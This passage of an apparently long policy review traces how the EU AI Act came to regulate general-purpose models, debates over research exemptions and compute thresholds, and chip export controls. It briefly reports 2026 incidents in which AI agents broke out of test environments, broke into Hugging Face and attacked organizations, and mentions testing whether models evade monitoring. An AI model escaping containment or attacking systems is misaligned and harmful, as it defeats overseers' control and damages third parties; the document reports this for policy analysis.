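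If the same company sells a spam filter, it has none of these duties. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute contrasts these two products in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). The two programs might be nearly the same inside, since each reads a piece of text and scores it, but a spam filter's mistake makes somebody miss an email, while the other program's may lose somebody a job.

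### ChatGPT under the 2021 draft

The draft gives odd results for ChatGPT. The service would have counted as AI because the definition covered software that generates content. OpenAI did not design it for a banned use. Whether it was high-risk would have depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for conversation, which is not on the high-risk list. Its main duty would have been to tell users that they were talking to a machine, which most of them already knew.

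If a manager pastes 50 job applications into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, the chatbot does the same work as the ranking program and poses the same danger to the applicants. But it is not clear that anyone has the duties the draft attached to the ranking program. OpenAI did not intend this use. The manager is only a user, and the draft's main duties for users applied to high-risk systems. Under one clause, a company became a provider if it changed the purpose of a high-risk system, but ChatGPT was not high-risk to begin with.

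Companies also build products on models they did not make. A small firm might sell a hiring tool that sends each application to OpenAI's GPT-3 and shows the employer a score. As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm would have to answer for the quality of the training data and explain how the system works, but it has never seen the data, and OpenAI keeps the weights. OpenAI could supply this information, but under the draft it would have few obligations to the firm because it had sold a text service with no high-risk purpose. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* treats this as a problem of accountability along the whole supply chain, since the same model may write code for one customer and give medical advice for another.

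A fault in the model also spreads to the tools built on it. If GPT-3 marked down job applications from women, every hiring tool built on it might do so too, and an inspector who examined the tools one at a time would keep finding the same fault without reaching its source. Other dangers do not depend on any listed use, since a model as good at breaking into computers as Claude Mythos Preview is dangerous whatever its stated purpose.

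### Warnings before ChatGPT

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute and others told the Commission in a public consultation that the draft did not deal with models that cut across its high-risk categories. The institute wanted the law to address general-purpose AI directly, and Uuk later helped shape the rules that did so. In the same month, researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that others adapt to many tasks, and warned that anything built on it inherits its defects.

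Hall remembers a different order of events, in which the EU was making final changes to the Act when ChatGPT changed everything. Uuk has an interest in the story because his own organization gave the warning, but the drafting documents support his dates. They also show that the EU had more left to do than Hall suggests. An EU law needs the agreement of the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament, and neither had adopted its position in November 2022.

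| Date | Text | Duties for the maker of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None specific to such models |
| November 2021 | First Council compromise | An explicit exemption |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | A separate set of rules, in tiers |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, stricter ones for the riskiest models |

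### From an exemption to a set of duties

The Council's first response was to exempt general-purpose AI systems from the law's requirements. On November 29, 2021, Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added an article under which these systems have no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger the requirements. A company that built such a system into a hiring tool would become the tool's provider, and the system's maker would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

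The Slovenian text was consistent with the idea that risk comes from purpose, since a system with no purpose would then leave nothing to regulate until somebody gave it one. Uuk calls the text the earliest hint that the use-based structure had a gap. Lawmakers had evidently noticed the gap, but the text would have made it part of the law.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed separate treatment for general-purpose AI. On December 6 the Council adopted a position that gave the makers of such systems some duties. The law firm blog post *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply to them directly, and that a later legal act would specify how to adapt those rules after a detailed impact assessment. ChatGPT had been public for only six days, too short a time to have shaped the text. The post's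 examples of general-purpose AI are speech and image recognition software, which a manufacturer might put into several products but which would not be used to draft a contract.

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, during the public debate about ChatGPT, and wanted specific rules for foundation models. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December. Under the final Act, every maker of a general-purpose AI model must produce technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category that depends largely on how much computing power was used in training. Makers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also test them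 for dangerous behavior, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders.

These rules help the firm with the hiring tool, because OpenAI must now give it the information it needs. A different clause covers the manager with the 50 applications, since anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

How much credit the EU deserves for this is debatable. Uuk thinks the history shows that its institutions can adapt. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that lawmakers could add the new rules only because they were still negotiating. Reuel and Undheim argue that the Act might have been largely ineffective for foundation models if these had come into wide use after it became law. They want governments to plan for revision from the start instead of treating a law as finished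 for the next five or ten years.

The Act leaves the details of the new duties to a code of practice, which the Commission can update without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Uuk accepts that critics can reasonably ask whether a voluntary code is strong enough.

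### The case for regulating uses

Industry groups disliked the change. In 2022 BusinessEurope, which lobbies for European employers, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Its members stood to gain from lighter rules, but there is a good argument for its position. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the employer knows what the job involves, who has applied and whether anyone checks the ranking. Laboratory tests of the model can't settle those matters. A person wrongly refused a loan also needs an answer from the bank, whichever model it used.

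Most of the Act still bases its rules on uses. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as regulating by risk and use case rather than by technical architecture. In July 2026, lawmakers responded to a newer harm from image generators by amending the Act to extend its list of banned practices. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the additions cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

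The same amendment postponed much of the original scheme by giving companies more time to meet the high-risk rules for areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules were due to apply in August 2026. AKOS gives the new date as December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules lawmakers added late for general-purpose models are already in force, but most of the Commission's original rules are not, so nobody can yet compare their results.

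As of December 2026, events have weakened the assumption that an AI system has one purpose from which regulators can judge its risk. The narrower claim that many harms depend on how a system is used has held up well. For example, an employer can still treat job applicants unfairly with a model that passed every safety test.

### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations of models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before the duties began. By July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125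 staff.

The Commission's first big case under the AI Act came from incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in August the Commission confirmed its first formal requests for information, which went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about 30 other companies.

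In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiries into the two laboratories public. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it had judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

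Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The Commission's new powers may not cover these incidents. Product law normally applies once a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act follows that pattern. The Slovenian text of November 2021, which exempted general-purpose AI, also introduced an exemption for research. It excluded systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it did not regulate other research unless it led to a product. Pingen records that the Council kept a research exemption in its December 2022 position, and the final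 Act has one too. In 2021 the exemption was a reasonable way to protect science, since a model on a researcher's computer was unlikely to attack a company.

Some lawyers now argue that the exemption puts the tests outside the law. According to the commentary on Huxiu, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a provider is somebody who puts a model on the market. If a company never releases a model, its duties may therefore never begin. This matters in the OpenAI case because an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to the company's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

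Before the break-ins, Pistillo (2025) wrote *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* for Apollo Research, a safety organization. He thinks the Act arguably applies when a company uses a system internally, unless it developed the system solely for scientific research. Research and testing before that stage are arguably exempt, so an agent's escape during a test seems to be exempt too. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to trials that a company plans outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to have no internet access.

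The Commission has a reply if the model, or a version of it, is also on sale. Pistillo notes that the makers of models covered by the Act must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. The law firm guide *Generally Speaking* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) reports the Commission's view that this life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Poor containment during a test could then count as a failure to manage the risks of a commercial model. Stanciuc mentions people familiar with the inquiry who see the incidents similarly. The reply is weaker if the model never leaves the company, although Andrš argues that the Act may still cover it.

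The same uncertainty affects the duty to report accidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the break-in.

Companies often use their models for some time before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. California's SB 53, written four years after the Commission's draft, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no equally explicit provision, so if the Commission fines a developer for failing to manage those risks, a court may have to decide whether the Act already required it to.

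## Computing power as a point of control

EU lawmakers chose the amount of computing used in training as the main way to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. Their reasoning goes back to a handful of studies of AI chips from 2018 to 2021. These studies assumed that progress in AI depends on large numbers of specialized chips, and that governments can count and restrict chips more easily than code or ideas. By March 2023 language models had borne out this premise more clearly than any other in early AI governance research, but part of it was in doubt by December 2026.

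### Hardware research before GPT-3

In early 2018, people writing about AI and society usually mentioned computing power only in passing, as something that had helped make recent breakthroughs possible. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, thought they were overlooking how governments could use it to regulate AI, since chip production is more centralized than software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to shield from regulation. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, and thought competition over chips could make AI a flashpoint between the United States and China. He also expected ethical codes to become harder to enforce as more people gained the ability to use AI.

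Hwang warned that this advantage "may not be permanent". Researchers were working on one-shot learning, in which a machine learns from very few examples, and transfer learning, in which it applies what it knows from one field to another. Hwang thought either might reduce the need for computing power, and a shortage of chips would give researchers a reason to try. Two years later GPT-3 could do a good deal of both, but OpenAI had achieved this by using far more computing power, so at first chips became more important.

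OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published two months after Hwang's paper, measured the trend. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier, trained on two graphics chips in under a week, to DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Over that period, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the usual pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. Most of the growth came from researchers using more chips at once and paying for them.

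In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the growth OpenAI had found, about tenfold a year, astoundingly fast and asked what would happen if it continued. That exact rate did not last, and a later count that ran to mid-2021 put the doubling time since 2012 at 6.2 months, or a little less than fourfold growth a year. Even the slower rate was far ahead of the improvement in chips, so the largest training runs kept getting more expensive.

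OpenAI chose to measure the computing used to train a single model, after considering and rejecting the capacity of the biggest data center. It thought training compute was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Lawmakers later chose the same measure.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with Brundage as first author, appeared in April 2020, a month before GPT-3. It focused more on checking companies' claims than on restricting what they built. It asked laboratories to measure in great detail the computing power used in one project, so that others could learn whether such accounts were practical. It also called on governments to fund computing power for academics, who otherwise could not test what companies said about their systems. According to a footnote, experts disagreed about how far progress depended on large amounts of computing power.

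Saif Khan studied where the chips come from. He worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), he and Alexander Mann explain that these chips are fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs because their designers accept worse performance at everything else. A developer who cannot buy them can use ordinary processors, but the same work takes much more time and electricity.

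In two supply-chain studies published in January 2021, Khan and his colleagues traced chip production back to the factories and the machines they used. Only a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, could make the most advanced chips. They depended on machines that use ultraviolet light to print extremely fine circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands made those machines. China was investing heavily in its own industry but still needed foreign equipment. CSET argued that the United States and other democracies had a strategic interest in keeping China reliant on them for the best chips.

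### What scaling added

These studies would have mattered less if AI had developed as many people expected in 2018, through a long series of specialized systems. Thousands of organizations can afford to train a face-recognition program, which needs little computing power compared with a large language model. The argument for governing AI through computing power became much stronger once the scaling laws and GPT-3 had linked general ability to the size of the training run. If the most capable models need the most computing power, and only a few firms make the chips that can provide it, a government that knows where the chips are also knows who could build such a model.

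Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including Brundage, Belfield and Bengio, made the argument most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than other inputs: large data centers are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count chips, and the supply chain is concentrated. An algorithm has none of these properties, and a researcher can take one to a new employer in her head.

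Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute $C$:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI had used the same arithmetic in 2018, multiplying by two and then by three.

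GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, more than 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ is about 32 times GPT-3's total.

The formula appeals to regulators because developers can apply it before training starts, whereas they can test what a model can do only once it exists.

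### Export controls and legal thresholds

On October 7, 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of communication between chips. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower communication that complied with the rule, and a year later the department changed the limits to cover that version.

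American controls on equipment would have achieved little if China could buy the same machines elsewhere. Khan had recommended working with Japan and the Netherlands, and both countries announced their own controls in mid-2023, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Hwang and Khan had anticipated the policy well.

Export controls on chips have been hard to enforce. CNAS (2024) points out that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, so the controls apply to whole categories of buyer regardless of what they want the chips for. Exporters check customers against a government blacklist, but IAPS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* notes that a smuggler can get around it by setting up a shell company for a few thousand dollars.

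One remedy would be to build the checks into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines chips that could report their location, how their owner has connected them and how much computing a training run has used. The paper continues the 2020 report's discussion of verification, but still lists many open questions about making such mechanisms robust.

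Legislators used computing power differently, to decide which models deserve attention.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | $10^{26}$ | Developer reports safety tests to the government (repealed January 2025) |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | $10^{25}$ | Model counts as posing systemic risk unless its maker shows otherwise |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | $10^{26}$ | Model counts as a "frontier model" |

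The thresholds were filters, meant to spare most developers paperwork and direct officials to the few models worth examining. Nobody claimed that a model becomes dangerous at exactly $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's threshold is somewhat flexible, because the Commission can add a model below it to the systemic-risk category and can change the threshold itself.

### Getting more from each operation

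A filter of this kind works only while a given number of operations buys roughly the same ability, and it buys more every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient annually. At that rate, the computing needed to reach some fixed level of ability after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = \frac{C(0)}{6^{t}}$$

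A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year, and would drop below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. At the same rate, the number of operations needed would have fallen 250-fold over the three years or so since Biden's order, to about $4 \times 10^{23}$, which is close to the figure for GPT-3.

The last result is hard to take literally, and other measurements suggest that the rate depends heavily on what is measured. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better methods 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year.

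Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, which may explain much of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, observes that many improvements help large models far more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If he is right, a group with a small hidden cluster gains less from the latest methods than a large laboratory does, which makes controlling chips slightly more promising.

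Export controls have the same problem as thresholds. IAPS explains that officials who want to keep blocking access to a particular dangerous capability have to restrict more chips each year, including progressively weaker ones, which places a growing burden on ordinary buyers.

DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, was an early example. V3 activates only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and only active parameters count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Hwang's suspicion that scarcity would encourage efficiency looks reasonable here, although American companies with plenty of chips were also becoming more efficient.

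### Ability that pretraining does not measure

The formula also describes only pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses computing power on every request.

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137.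 Comparisons between companies are rough because each measures loss on its own data, but the Sonnet comparison is within one company.

The timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models.

A law can count the operations used in reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, as SB 53 does, but that total does not include the computing that customers use afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do things together that one copy could not, yet the underlying model's training compute was the same however many copies were running.

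### Kaplan's figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and suggested that laboratories use this measure to pace themselves. Each would stop at an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which surprised many people who follow compute policy.

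Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks had objected to a proposed federal threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs, arguing that it would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at roughly $10^{27}$, a hundred times higher. Most Claude models were evidently trained with at most a tenth of that compute.

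According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same point about algorithms on X. He also confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which did more than any other to make training compute seem like the key number to track.

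Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall below California's computing threshold, and they would also have fallen below the reporting threshold in Biden's order if it were still in force. This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, since a single model above the threshold brings a developer under the law, but a rule meant to single out frontier models now misses some of them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to get right at the start.

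The EU's lower line has aged better. In a LessWrong discussion of Kaplan's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that recent versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, have about 450 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 60 tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the formula gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}$$

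If the guess is right, training such a model takes seven times as much computing power as the European threshold and somewhat less than the American ones. But the EU threshold is low enough to include models no longer considered advanced, and as algorithms improve each year, more capable models can be trained without reaching it.

backslashN (2026) began the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform*, calling the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Under one such proposal, Plan A, researchers could publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less computing than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous, and inspectors would have many more of them to find.

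Nesov was less alarmed. Kaplan had said "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov estimated that even the newest methods would need about $10^{26}$ operations to match the original Fable 5, which is still a very large run. Another commenter concluded only that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers thought, so a pause could not last as long. That seems right. Compute controls can still delay a rival or a secret project, but for less time than their designers hoped.

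Pretraining loss would not be a satisfactory replacement. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that laboratories could use a pause to look for better training methods. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measured capabilities have not accelerated comparably. Anthropic prefers to test what finished models can do, including whether they can evade monitoring, and to track how much of the development work AI is doing. In June, the US government had already chosen classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models its order covers.

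### Computing power as a developer's capacity

In the same post Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his figures, because a laboratory finds ways to train models with less compute by running many experiments, and those experiments are not counted in the total for the model it eventually sells. Training compute has become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but the computing power a developer controls still strongly indicates how fast it can improve.

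Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the second relationship, which he takes from Greenblatt:

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI makes a laboratory's researchers four times as productive but their computing power stays the same, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast, because ideas must wait to be tested. If their computing power also grows fourfold, progress is four times as fast. METR had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that accounting for this lowers AI's own share to less than half. He concludes that regulation should restrict the computing power used for research. The exponents in the calculation are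 one researcher's assumption, though Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on the exact equation.

Chip export controls were always meant to limit the total computing a country's developers can do, whatever models they train, so better algorithms weaken the controls less than they weaken a compute threshold. An American company with ten times as many chips can use the same new methods as a Chinese company. CNAS (2026) reports that American AI companies cannot get enough chips, and they would hardly be competing for them if better algorithms had made chips unimportant. Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier despite four years of controls, though nobody can say with confidence how close they would be without the controls.

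Computing power is harder to regulate inside a company, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers or test a safety measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists three things it thinks the public should be able to see, including how computing power is allocated. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that companies limit the share they use to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and just over half of the computing power then goes to serving customers.

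Each company would log every job its chips run, including the job's purpose, the hours used, and the person or program that started it. This is a much larger version of the detailed accounting that the 2020 report proposed as a trial at one or two laboratories. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for instance by disguising research as something else. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

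## How fast the work dated and what lasted

Each of the seven bodies of work rested on several premises. The table lists a central premise from each, its month of publication, and the first event that seriously tested it.

| Premise | Published | Test event | Months between | What survived | Did the premise come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI would follow a long run of specialized systems (Dafoe) | August 2018 | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 21 | Questions about racing, verification and the cost of safety | No |
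| Few others would soon build what OpenAI withheld (GPT-2) | February 2019 | Replications, by August 2019 | 6 | Controlled access through a service | Partly, with Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| The most general AI would be a goal-seeking agent (Bostrom) | July 2014 | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 70 | The argument about why agents seek power | Yes, in altered form, by July 2026 |
| The public would notice late (Yudkowsky) | October 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 61 | Doubts about whether institutions would cope | No |
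| Data would put China ahead (Lee) | September 2018 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 50 | China as the main rival | No, China narrowed the gap by other means |
| An AI system has one purpose, which determines its risk (draft AI Act) | April 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 | Rules for particular uses | No |
| Governments can govern AI through chips (Hwang) | March 2018 | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 26 | Limits on a country's total computing power | It never failed outright, but part of it was in doubt by December 2026 |

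Dafoe's agenda appeared in August 2018, 21 months before the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The Commission's draft appeared in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT in November 2022. The median of the seven intervals is 26 months, which is also the interval for Hwang's premise about chips. That was the only premise that its test event supported, so in that case the interval measures how long it took for the supporting evidence to arrive.

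### Choosing the test event

How long an idea lasted depends heavily on which event is taken to have overturned it. Dafoe's premise lasted 15 months if that event was the high Winograd score of November 2019, and 51 months if it was the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's belief in controlling a model through publication lasted six months if the replications overturned it, and about four years if the leak of LLaMA's weights did.

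Using one event for every premise is less informative, though it looks fairer, because the interval then depends only on when each premise was written. The median interval is 21 months to the GPT-3 paper and 51 months to ChatGPT. The difference is exactly the 30 months between the two releases, and it would be the same for any other set of premises.

The event used to test a premise has to fit that premise. The GPT-3 paper is a fair test of a claim about what machines would be able to do, since any researcher could read it, but most of the public had never heard of GPT-3, so it is a poor test of a claim about them.

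The draft AI Act's interval is minus 11 months if measured to the GPT-3 paper, which presented a model with no single purpose before the Commission published the draft. A specialist could have seen the problem this posed on the day the draft came out, and the Future of Life Institute pointed it out four months later. The 19 months in the table therefore measure how long the problem took to become obvious to everybody rather than how long the draft was sound.

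### Technical form, inputs and incentives

Perhaps claims about the form of AI systems date quickly, while claims about what goes into them or why people build them hold up. Dafoe, Bostrom and the Commission all made claims about form, and GPT-3 alone cast doubt on all three because it was a general system that did nothing until somebody gave it text.

Hwang and Lee both made claims in 2018 about the inputs to AI. Hwang's claim about chips held up, but Lee's claim about data did not. By data Lee meant customer records, which were of little use for training language models, so his claim depended partly on the kind of AI being built. Hwang's depended less on this, since training compute had been rising for image classifiers and Go programs before language models continued the trend.

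Arguments about incentives have held up best. Dafoe's worry that a developer in a race will skimp on safety applies to any product that rewards the first to build it. The structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described stayed relevant both when language models seemed to have no goals and when agents returned. Dafoe's economic argument for expecting few leaders has also held up.

But the fastest failure in the table was also a misjudgment of what other people would do. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 depended on rivals and students holding back, and some of them replicated the model partly to prove that they could. Arguments about incentives seem to hold up better when they concern a motive that nearly every company has, such as profit, than when they depend on strangers choosing to cooperate.

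### Proposals, concepts and measurements

Specific proposals might also date faster than concepts, as many of the early ones did. OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2 in nine months, no country set up Bostrom's single international project, and the Partnership on AI wrote advice for conferences just as the leading laboratories stopped depending on them. But Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence helped make sense of the Hugging Face attack twelve years after he published it.

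Khan's call for joint controls on chipmaking equipment is an important exception. It was very specific, and the governments he had in mind adopted such controls. The AI Act is another, since most of it still consists of rules about particular uses.

Concepts also survive easily, because hardly anything can refute a distinction. Sorting risks into accidents, misuse and structure would be possible in almost any world, so the survival of that scheme is weak evidence that it is useful. A better test is whether a concept leads to different decisions in different cases. Shevlane and Dafoe's account of publication meets this test, because it supports telling defenders about software flaws much more strongly than it supports releasing a text generator.

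Measurements last if people read them as dated observations. The finding that 82 percent of Americans wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed in June 2018 will always be true of that month. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, makes the same point about tests of language models. A report that GPT-4o scored 68 percent in September 2024 stays true, but writing "Large language models achieve 68%" extends the result to models that nobody has tested.

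Iacono examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study appeared, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a successor. He picked the studies for variety, so they cannot represent the whole field, but delays are similar in larger counts. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models and reports a median model age of 474 days. That median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026.

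*Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that the typical paper tested models weaker than the best one publicly available at the time. It also estimates that about half of the abstracts it audited present their conclusions as applying to "AI" in general. Similarly, a reader could easily mistake Dafoe's 2018 observation that AI could not answer Winograd schemas for a lasting fact about machines.

Iacono suggests that claims about what models can do need frequent checking, while findings about trust, learning and institutions often age more slowly. He has not tested this idea, and the opinion surveys support it only in part. Americans' wish for AI to be managed carefully looked much the same in 2018 and 2026, but their general concern about AI rose sharply within months in 2023.

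### One assumed future or several

Work that allows for several futures should be harder to overtake than work that assumes one. Dafoe's agenda fits this expectation, because it covered so many possibilities that most of its questions would still apply even if he was wrong about the order in which AI abilities would appear. Lee assumed that an age of implementation had begun, so his forecast made little allowance for another breakthrough like the one language models brought.

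The chip studies are a problem for this explanation. They assumed that progress would depend on enormous computing power, and they anticipated actual policy better than anything else in the table. A researcher who had spread the same effort evenly over ten routes to advanced AI would have had less to offer when governments wanted a plan for chips. Covering everything also takes a lot of a small field's time, and a long unranked list does little to help researchers decide what to study first.

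*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends funding work, such as safety research and better measurement of what AI can do, that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. It argues that forecasting is still useful because good indicators show decision-makers when to revisit a policy that depends on a particular timeline. On this view, a plan can safely assume one future if its makers specify in advance which signs would prove them wrong.

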